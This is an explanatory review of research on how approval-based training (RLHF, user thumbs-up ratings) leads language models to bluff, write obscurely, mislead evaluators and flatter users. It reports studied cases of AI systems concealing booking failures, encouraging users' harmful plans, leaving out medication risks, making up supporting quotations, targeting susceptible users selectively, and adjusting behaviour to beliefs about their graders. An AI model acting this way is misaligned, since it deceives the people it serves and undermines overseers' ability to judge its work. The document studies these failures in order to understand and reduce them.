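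The experiments tested this prediction in seven set-ups, which also included logic problems and school mathematics. No run in which honesty earned more reward ended in widespread bluffing. In six of the seven set-ups, there was also a lower reward for honesty at which every run ended in widespread bluffing. One of the models trained on code began with a *p* of 0.735, so the reward for a genuine bug had to be about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff for honesty to earn more.

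Near the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at producing valid answers before it stopped trying. On a logic task that rewarded honesty 5% too little, the model improved in time in four runs, which drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. In four control runs, the grader rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving brought no extra reward, and all four runs ended in bluffing.

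Approval training could involve the same kind of race, between rising accuracy and a drift towards dense answers. An assistant that is right 70% of the time would start to drift towards dense answers, but it might drift back if training raised its accuracy above 76% while it still wrote some plain ones. This is an extrapolation, since the bluff in these experiments was a one-word verdict and nobody had to read anything difficult. After honesty had collapsed on one logic task, a simple classifier could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. A model can therefore keep the information it would need to recognise its weak answers and obfuscate only those, even after training has taught it to bluff.

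A trained model may have foresight even though training has none. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared early and late versions of a model from the same reinforcement learning process. Researchers gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that adjusts its behaviour to its beliefs about graders might write densely on a question where training had never rewarded density.

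### Whose incentive is it?

A shop that hides a fee keeps the money, but a developer may be worse off when its assistant hides an error. The assistant's reward is only a number in a training run, and users who lose money on a bad loan because of the error may cancel their subscriptions. Wen and colleagues therefore study misleading answers as something developers do not intend. A developer that earns money from satisfied users does have some interest in approval itself, but only while those users remain satisfied.

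*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's principal-agent theory of employment, in which workers neglect the parts of a job that their employer doesn't measure. Wang and Huang assume that an assistant divides limited effort among several qualities of its answers. The reward covers only some of these qualities, so the assistant puts less effort into the others than the developer would like. The assistant only has to behave as if it were dividing effort this way, and doesn't have to plan anything.

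Suppose a developer cares equally about how correct an answer looks and how easy it is to check, but rewards only the first. If the reward accounts for 80% of the assistant's behaviour and the developer's real aims for the other 20%, the assistant gives ease of checking a fifth of the weight it gives to looking correct. If results on each rise with the square root of effort, the assistant puts about 4% of its effort into making answers checkable, compared with 50% if it followed only the developer's aims.

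Wang and Huang's theory explains neglect of clarity better than it explains obfuscation. Under their theory, an assistant that puts no effort into clarity may write badly, but it has no reason to make a clear answer worse. It would have a reason only if dense writing itself increased the measured quality, as it does in the approval model by making wrong answers look right.

A developer that noticed the problem could change the reward. But if it compared two versions of an assistant by asking evaluators like those used in training, it would see 81% approval for the dense version and 70% for the plain one. Choosing which version to release on that basis would repeat the mistake made in training, even if the evaluators and questions were all new.

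### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The closest formal result on approval training comes from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They consider evaluators who see only part of what an assistant did, such as a log of its commands, and who form beliefs about the rest. RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best according to those beliefs. Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluators' estimate differs from the true value of what the assistant did. Overestimation error is the amount by which the estimate is too high, and underestimation error is the amount by which it is too low. On average, therefore,

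apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

In the approval model, 50 of every 100 answers are right. When the answers are plain, evaluators approve all the right ones and wrongly approve 20 others, so total approvals are 50 + 20 = 70. When the answers are dense, evaluators wrongly approve 36 and wrongly reject 5, so total approvals are 50 + 36 − 5 = 81.

Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that looks best to evaluators with the behaviour that is actually best, and define two ways the first can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better than the second and evaluators overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, evaluators underestimate it less, but its true value is lower because the assistant has put too much effort into making a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who uses a whole weekly meeting to explain last week's work, leaving no time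 to discuss what to do next.

The paper's main theorem covers cases where the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and vice versa. In these cases, RLHF must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation. If one behaviour has a lower true value than another but a higher apparent value, evaluators must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less.

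One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. With invented numbers, a working installation is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error message −5, and a failure with a hidden message −7, because the user doesn't know what to fix. Installation fails half the time, so showing errors averages 2.5 points and hiding them averages 1.5.

A user who finds nothing in the log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. Not trying is worth zero, so if she thinks a hidden failure has probability *p*, the expected value of the empty log to her is −7*p*. Unless *p* is above 71%, she will prefer the empty log to a visible error, and RLHF will teach the assistant to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation.

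More suspicion doesn't always help. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the assistant can print a long record that the user would rather not read. Suppose having to read the record takes away one point of value for her. Printing it looks worth 2 points on average, since she sees a success worth 9 half the time and a failure worth −5 otherwise. An empty log looks worth 10 points times her confidence that it means success. If she is less than 20% confident, the assistant prints the long record, which is overjustification. If she is more confident, it gets the most approval by skipping the installation, because that always leaves the log empty. Attempting the installation without printing the record is the most valuable behaviour, but it never looks best to her.

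A page-long answer can therefore be a correct one that is overjustified to satisfy a suspicious borrower, or a wrong one that wins her trust through its length, which is deceptive inflation. The extra length of an overjustified answer may help her find out whether the advice is right.

Lang and colleagues simulated both installation examples with an artificial evaluator. The switch points matched their theory exactly for the hidden errors and in all but four cases for the long record. They also gave the training procedure information about what the evaluator could see and believed. In three of four test cases, this produced the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the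 evaluator's choices could not show how it would value each kind of success.

The theorem describes what training would favour given unlimited comparisons and evaluators who correctly work out expected values from their beliefs. If the evaluators also knew exactly how the assistant behaves, their estimates would be right on average and the distortion would disappear. The most important limit for obfuscation is that Lang and colleagues leave out cases where the assistant directly controls what evaluators see by telling them what happened, as it does when it answers a question about a loan.

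### From hidden facts to difficult ones

The borrower can see every word of the page-long answer, so none of the text is hidden from her. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to people in her position. It describes each thing an assistant does by a list of features that the evaluator cares about, such as whether a proof is correct. An evaluator may see the whole proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct because she lacks the skill to judge it. Her feedback depends on the features she believes are present, whether she is mistaken because she lacks information or because the answer is too hard for her to judge.

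Lang and Forré propose to use this in training. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watching a simulated robot hand approved when it seemed to have grasped a ball, although it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as a preference for grasping the ball. Similarly, approval of the dense loan answer could count as a preference for correct arithmetic, which the answer doesn't contain. But it is difficult to find out what people believe about each answer. Lang and Forré suggest that other AI models might help represent those beliefs, but have not tested this.

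An assistant can also have good reasons to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies an assistant that shares the user's goals completely. In the paper, the assistant interferes with the user's observations if it leaves her with less information than another action with the same practical effects would have. This is close to making something harder to find out than it needs to be. The paper proves that the best assistant must sometimes interfere, for example when more information would cause the user to make more mistakes. Leaving 72 monthly payments out of an answer about a loan could help the user in this way. Withholding information is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is seeking approval, unless its users also make worse decisions.

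Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, ask how large a penalty would remove the incentive to deceive. In their method, a second model reads the full record of an assistant's work and tries to expose any deception. The assistant loses reward if a verifier finds the accusation sound. With a perfect verifier, deception stops increasing the assistant's expected reward if the expected penalty is greater than the extra evaluation error that the deception creates. In the approval model with half the answers wrong, dense writing raises approval by 11 points without making the answers more accurate, so the average penalty would have to exceed 11 points. If the penalty fell only on dense wrong answers and the second model caught all of them, it would have to exceed 22 points for each.

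Li and colleagues tested the method on small models in role-playing, search and shopping tasks. It reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative in the role-playing task, and it still worked when the monitor was weaker than the assistant. The method might catch the faulty arithmetic in the dense loan answer. But it penalizes the assistant only when the monitor proves deception, and the monitor might be unable to prove any from a list of 72 correct payments with no total.

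## Has training on ratings been shown to make answers harder to check?

The most direct test so far is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, published in 2025. They trained language models on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. People approved more of the answers from after the training, although those answers were no more accurate. Other researchers have since found serious faults in one half of the experiment, but they did not rerun the other half, which bears more closely on obfuscation.

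### Two tasks and three rewards

One task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of about 34 automatic tests each. The two models, versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters each.

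Wen and colleagues ran the training on the story questions twice, using a task-specific reward model in one run and a general one in the other. The task-specific model learned from people's judgements of arguments about such stories. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for code, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests. The substitute therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its results correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's judgements and another's.

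Thirty-five freelancers evaluated the answers about stories, and ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could read the story as they worked. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and none of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

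| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot have come from the model failing different questions after training.

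The first two rows also show roughly where the extra approval came from. If correctness had stayed the same, the rise in approval would equal the extra wrong answers people accepted minus the extra right ones they rejected, and the rise in the error rate would equal the sum of the two. On that assumption, people accepted about 14 more wrong programs in every 100, while the number of right ones they rejected barely changed. For stories with the task-specific reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and rejected about five more right ones.

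### Better arguments for wrong answers

On the story questions, the trained model misled people mainly by arguing better. Before training, it sometimes started by defending answer A and ended up defending B, which made the mistake easy to notice. After training, its arguments were consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence supported its answer. For a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of figures for the economic benefits, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

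An argument like this is probably easier to read than the muddled one it replaced. It is more like the false claim about a restaurant booking than the page-long loan answer, because it is clear but untrue. The evaluators could have searched the story for the quotations, but few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. These results are evidence of persuasive error, but they don't show that the answers became harder to understand.

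### Programs that were harder to read

Wen and colleagues found direct evidence that a model's programs became less readable after training. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, which are small named blocks of code that each do one job, and higher cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate routes through a program.

In one example, the original model put its main logic in a function called "check", where evaluators easily found the mistake. The trained model attempted the same problem with nested loops and conditions and no helper functions. Evaluators couldn't follow the logic, so they wrote tests instead, and the program passed them all. It would have passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for that problem, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

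Lower effort doesn't explain the evaluators' additional mistakes. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, up from 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. But these times are a poor measure of how hard the programs were to check, because the 600-second limit left little room for an increase. On the stories, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. Under such tight limits, answers that are harder to check lead to more mistakes instead of more time spent.

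Only ten people judged the programs. Nine of them made more mistakes after the model was trained, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

It is also unclear how much the tangled code contributed to the evaluators' mistakes. Evaluators often began by looking for common errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs could also pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. Anyone who relied on simple tests would have missed the errors even in a readable program with the same behaviour.

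More importantly, nobody read the code during training. The reward depended only on whether a program passed two tests, so a clear program and a tangled one that produced the same outputs earned the same reward. Training therefore can't have rewarded tangled code for hiding errors from a reader. Perhaps the code became tangled because a model that learns to pass a few easy tests tends to pile up special cases. The programs were harder to check, but the experiment gives no reason to call the obfuscation strategic.

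The published comparison covers only incorrect programs, so it does not show whether the model wrote them more densely than correct ones. The correct programs may have become equally tangled.

### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) question this work, which they had set out to build on. They reran the story experiment with the general reward model, using the original code, and at first saw the same pattern, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But a trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

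They found the likely cause in the code, which cut every story to fewer than 500 tokens before the model saw it. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened ones contained enough information to answer the question. In about 86% to 88% of cases, they did not, so the model could usually only guess and make its guess sound convincing.

The reward models had even less information, because they were given the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story. They had no way to distinguish an invented quotation from a real one. The original paper's appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the story is not among them, but readers could easily have missed why this matters.

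Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They needed a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered, instead of answering first. Accuracy rose to just over 70%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The reward rose too, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

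In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the changed prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which confirms that the missing text had prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but this test suggests that the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove it. They did not test those two changes separately.

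Wen and colleagues count a rise in reward without a rise in correctness as reward hacking, so correctness does not have to fall.

### Does missing information imitate a hurried judge?

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately kept the article from the reward model, to imitate real people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. Earlier research on supervising AI had also used judges who could not see the text. The team added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long documents. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, because they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deception as such.

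The comparison with hurried judges is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes and the story can look up one suspicious quotation, as the human evaluators in the experiment could, but the reward model had no text to check quotations against. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier research had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. And judges' limited time doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer.

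Still, assistants sometimes answer questions when neither they nor their evaluators can establish the truth. The story experiments model that situation reasonably well, and they suggest that training will then reward whatever sounds right. They are a poor model of the borrower's loan question, because there the assistant has everything it needs to calculate the correct answer.

The reward model did not have the story, which may also explain why the model learned to argue well instead of writing obscurely. Without the story, the reward model would miss most errors even when they were stated plainly, so hiding them would have helped little. Self-contradiction was one of the few faults the reward model could detect, and training largely removed it.

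The re-examination involved no human evaluators. It shows that the repaired model made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could have been just as convincing. If people still accepted 70% of the model's wrong answers, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions when it was right 72% of the time, compared with 35 when it was right half the time. Users would be much better off, even though each error was no easier to spot.

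Chandna and colleagues, who presented their work at the same conference in 2026, question how much this experiment reveals about ordinary training on the judgements of paid evaluators. They do not dispute the general theory, and they accept that training on users' own feedback has produced misleading behaviour in practice.

### The 384-token limit

The criticisms of the story task don't automatically apply to the programs, because the programming reward didn't rely on a reward model. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so the best evidence of reduced readability has been neither reproduced nor overturned. They did find two flaws in the training code, which cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited every program to 384 tokens.

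The limit on length could have made the code denser. A program that breaks off halfway will normally fail its tests and get no reward, and helper functions use up tokens, so training would favour compact programs even if no one ever read them. This explains the missing helper functions better than the tangled control flow, since extra loops and conditions use tokens too. The shortened descriptions might explain the tangled control flow, if the model added branches to cover requirements it couldn't see. Chandna and colleagues think these faults could explain part of the result, but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

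One of the original experiments offers some support for that view. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed all its tests. Human evaluators' false positive rate rose much less than under the two-test reward, and when they judged programs, their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. If this training used the same 384-token limit, the limit alone cannot have caused most of the evaluators' extra mistakes. The researchers did not report how readable these programs were, so the limit could still have caused the tangled style.

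### Later studies of two open models

The closest thing to a replication is *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026). It studied two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, whose developers had published versions from successive stages of training. One stage was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The preferences can come from people or from another AI model, so this is only an approximate test of training on human ratings.

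The raters, three commercial AI models, judged each answer once on its own and once with the model's explanation. Good explanations should help raters reject wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, without causing them to abandon correct judgements. The table averages the results for both models over four sets of questions, two in mathematics and two on general academic knowledge.

| The answer | Raters' verdict from the answer alone | Judged correctly with the explanation, before preference training | Judged correctly with the explanation, after preference training |
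|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 55% | 52% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 90% | 86% |
| Right | Rejected | 51% | 63% |
| Right | Accepted | 88% | 89% |

Raters were more willing to accept almost any answer after the models' preference training. They caught fewer wrong answers in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the drop was largest on grade-school mathematics. Among wrong answers that looked right on their own, raters given Tulu's explanations rejected 72% before the training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent writing removes the cues that would otherwise reveal an error.

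But the raters also recognised more of the right answers. Zhu and colleagues' overall score, which weights the four rows of the table equally, fell only on grade-school mathematics and rose on the other three sets of questions for both models. The wrong answers also came from different questions before and after training. Tulu's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 66% to 82%, so the remaining errors were probably on harder questions, where mistakes are more difficult to catch. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

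Zhu and colleagues compared the AI raters with 19 students on a sample of mathematics answers and found moderate agreement. Explanations did not help the students, who judged 84% of answers correctly without one and 81% with one.

Simplifying the text didn't reliably help the AI raters either. When the researchers had a model cut repetition and filler from explanations, the score on grade-school mathematics fell by 0.06 to 0.08 for all three models tested. An explanation can evidently become easier to read without becoming easier to check, so readability measures alone aren't enough to tell whether training has made answers harder to check.

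*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compared a model before and after RLHF, and reports that the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. On one set of tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Weasel words and paltering can make the truth harder to work out, like the vague messages in the Munich experiment. However, counting such phrases doesn't measure how many more errors readers missed.

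### Preferences and checking time

Other studies tested whether people prefer answers that are harder to check, but did not train a model on those preferences. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions in six formats, with deliberate errors in some of the solutions. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step solutions. They also mistook correct solutions for wrong ones more often in the preferred formats, which they trusted but showed little willingness to check.

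If people's ratings followed the same pattern, approval training would favour the more elaborate formats and, as a side effect, make errors harder to find. But the participants in Lim and colleagues' study compared formats for the same correct answer, so their preferences might differ when one of the answers is wrong.

Preference training can also make code simpler. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), researchers trained models to prefer simple solutions. Cyclomatic complexity, which had risen in Wen and colleagues' programs, generally fell, at least among solutions that passed all their tests. Whether preference training makes code simpler or more tangled therefore depends on what the preferences reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, found no well-documented study that had used a readability reward model in reinforcement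 learning and then measured readability independently.

Checking time has received even less attention. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) measured it, but compared ways of displaying an explanation rather than versions of a model. People took an average of 64.7 seconds per question with ordinary step-by-step text and found the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive diagram, they took 57.9 seconds and found it 85.2% of the time. No comparable study appears to have measured how long people take, without a tight time limit, to check a model's answers from before and after approval training. The nearest figure is the 18 extra seconds that ten students spent on each program.

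## What do models learn when end users' approval is the target?

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, usually without knowing who asked. When developers train on users' own ratings, the rater is the person the model is talking to, and the conversation often reveals what that person believes, wants and understands. The model can therefore learn to treat different users differently.

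### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues ran experiments with simulated users, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and reacted to its replies. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-received conversations thumbs-up and the worst-received thumbs-down, trained the model on those labels, and started again with the updated version. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

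| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as returning to heroin | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a booking, which fails without the user seeing the error | To conceal the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping vital medication | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

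Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because their method could only reinforce replies that the model happened to produce, and it initially produced almost no harmful ones outside the advice setting. Some of the booking errors even came with an instruction to the model not to give false information. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar behaviour.

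Most of this behavior is flattery or plain falsehood, and the replies are easy to read. The advice setting comes closest to obfuscation, because a user who doesn't hear about the risks has to learn about them elsewhere.

### Finding the 2%

In these runs, every simulated user was willing to reward a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues considered that unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. The background information hinted that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and others independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice. It also learned this when the background didn't mention gullibility, so any detail that separates the two groups may be enough.

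Firms that profit from naive buyers usually can't be so selective. The hotel in the earlier example offered every guest the same terms, so hiding a fee was profitable only if more than a quarter of guests overlooked it. Suppose flattery raises approval by 40 points among susceptible users and lowers it by 30 points among the others. A model that flatters everyone gains approval overall only if more than about 43% of users are susceptible, while a model that can recognise susceptible users and flatter only them gains however few there are.

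A model could learn to obfuscate selectively in the same way. If the borrower mentions that she has never been good with numbers, it might give her the page-long answer, but give the one-sentence version to someone who sounds like an accountant. Nobody appears to have tested this. The therapy result shows only that training can produce this kind of selectivity when the reward differs between users.

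Selective behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2% of users were susceptible in the flattery example, average approval would rise by only 0.8 points, and the other 98% would have no reason to complain. In the experiment, the trained models often scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark, even when every user was susceptible. When only 2% were, the scores did not change at all. Benchmark questions don't contain the personal details that triggered the behaviour, so testers would need conversations like those used in training, which outsiders rarely have.

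Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also tried using another model to filter out harmful conversations, which often helped. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and used a subtler form of manipulation that seems harder to catch. Retailers on Pricewatch likewise found other ways to hide their charges after it restricted shipping fees, although they did so deliberately.

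These results depend on simulated users in situations that the researchers chose because they expected trouble. The results matter in practice if at least a few real users reward such replies, and there is some evidence that they do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Claude.ai, looking for conversations that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. However, these conversations were a small minority, and people who like to defer to an assistant may be more generous with their ratings.

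### What happened with GPT-4o

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with several other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

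The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were partly thumbs ratings, which had also been used in training, so the test was likely to miss any flaws in the ratings that the training had exploited.

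OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The case is still good evidence that a large company's testing can miss sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about obfuscation. OpenAI saw within days that something was wrong, because anyone who reads enough of the replies will notice the flattery. An error hidden in a difficult explanation would probably take longer to find.

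### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's trial of heart reactions provides figures that the GPT-4o case lacks. Han and colleagues gave real users one of three versions of the assistant, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the one that gave them a small weight received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness. The version that gave them a larger weight received 28% more hearts and scored 16% lower. The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, because hearts are rare.

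The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The assistant also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. In the version with the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

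None of this makes an answer harder to check. Replies also stayed about the same length, but the researchers had made sure that the reward model had little preference for long ones, so the trial can't show whether users would have rewarded length.

### False claims and half-truths

*Machine Bullshit* measures how training for user approval affects what models claim. In its shopping task, the user wants a product with a particular feature but sees only the prices of three products. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't mention it. They then trained the assistant for immediate user satisfaction.

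Before this training, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it knew the product lacked it, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After the training, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. If half of all products had the feature and the assistant knew the other half lacked it, its claims that a product had the feature would be true 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. The model's own estimates of what was true deteriorated much less than its claims did.

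The results for paltering, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out the risks, bear more directly on obfuscation than these false statements do. In this task, paltering became more common, and its estimated harm to users nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of how well their purchases turned out. The small harm from vague wording disappeared, and empty rhetoric did no measurable harm at either stage.

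The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims. An AI judge decided which answers contained it, and people who judged a sample agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The estimates of its harm are also correlations, so answers with paltering may have been worse in other respects.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. An audience of 20 invented characters chose between two messages, and the model then trained on the one the majority preferred. The table shows how far each trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50%, and how many of its messages a checking model flagged as false or misleading.

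| | Qwen: gain in win rate | Qwen: flagged messages, before and after | Llama: gain in win rate | Llama: flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 points | 0.9%, 1.4% | 6.3 points | 2.3%, 2.4% |
| Elections | 2.4 points | 5.7%, 7.0% | 4.2 points | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | 5.4 points | 1.7%, 4.0% | 2.8 points | 7.8%, 6.6% |

False claims usually increased, but the increases did not consistently match gains in approval. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful without becoming more popular, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more truthful. El and Zou emphasise relative increases. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, came from a second training method, under which the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, although the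 two figures come from different training methods.

In a check of one result with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The share of misleading pitches had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, so false claims can explain very little of that preference, and most of what the model learned about selling was presumably harmless.

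### Length, confidence and agreement

By 2024, researchers had established that human ratings and the reward models trained on them often favoured answers that were long, sounded confident or agreed with the user. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was still true of five reward models, four of them among the best publicly available.

The preference for length has reversed in several newer reward models. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model expand them to about 477. They then had reward models compare each version with a wrong solution of ordinary length. The oldest reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was long, but several newer ones chose it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length.

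The reward models still scored confident answers higher. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made them rank it above a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Readers can use hedges to decide which answers to check. If the assistant had told the borrower that it wasn't sure about the $600, she might have asked her bank. Training against such a reward model would discourage that warning, even though the assistant's sentences would be no harder to understand.

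The reward models' bias towards agreeing with users also persisted. When Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A simple adjustment to the models' internal activity reduced their biases about length and hedging, but could not remove agreement with wrong suggestions without also affecting agreement with right ones.

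Fixing one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising length can shift training pressure to other features that reward models favour, most likely agreement and expressed confidence. The heart trial fits this pattern, since the researchers controlled for length and the model became more cheerful instead. But they had no comparison model without the length control, and hearts would probably have encouraged cheerfulness anyway.

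### Do people like answers that are hard to read?

People's preferences can differ from reward models' scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly, using pairs of model-generated answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". This is obfuscation because the claim stays the same but is harder to understand. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

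On average, people slightly disliked the five features (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice), while the reward models favored them (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned this slight tendency into a much stronger preference, perhaps because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise.

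A mistake in the reward model could therefore train an assistant to write opaque answers that its users don't want. Direct feedback from users should discourage this kind of obfuscation. But the pairs were not designed to test whether jargon hides errors, so they don't show how jargon would affect approval of a wrong answer.

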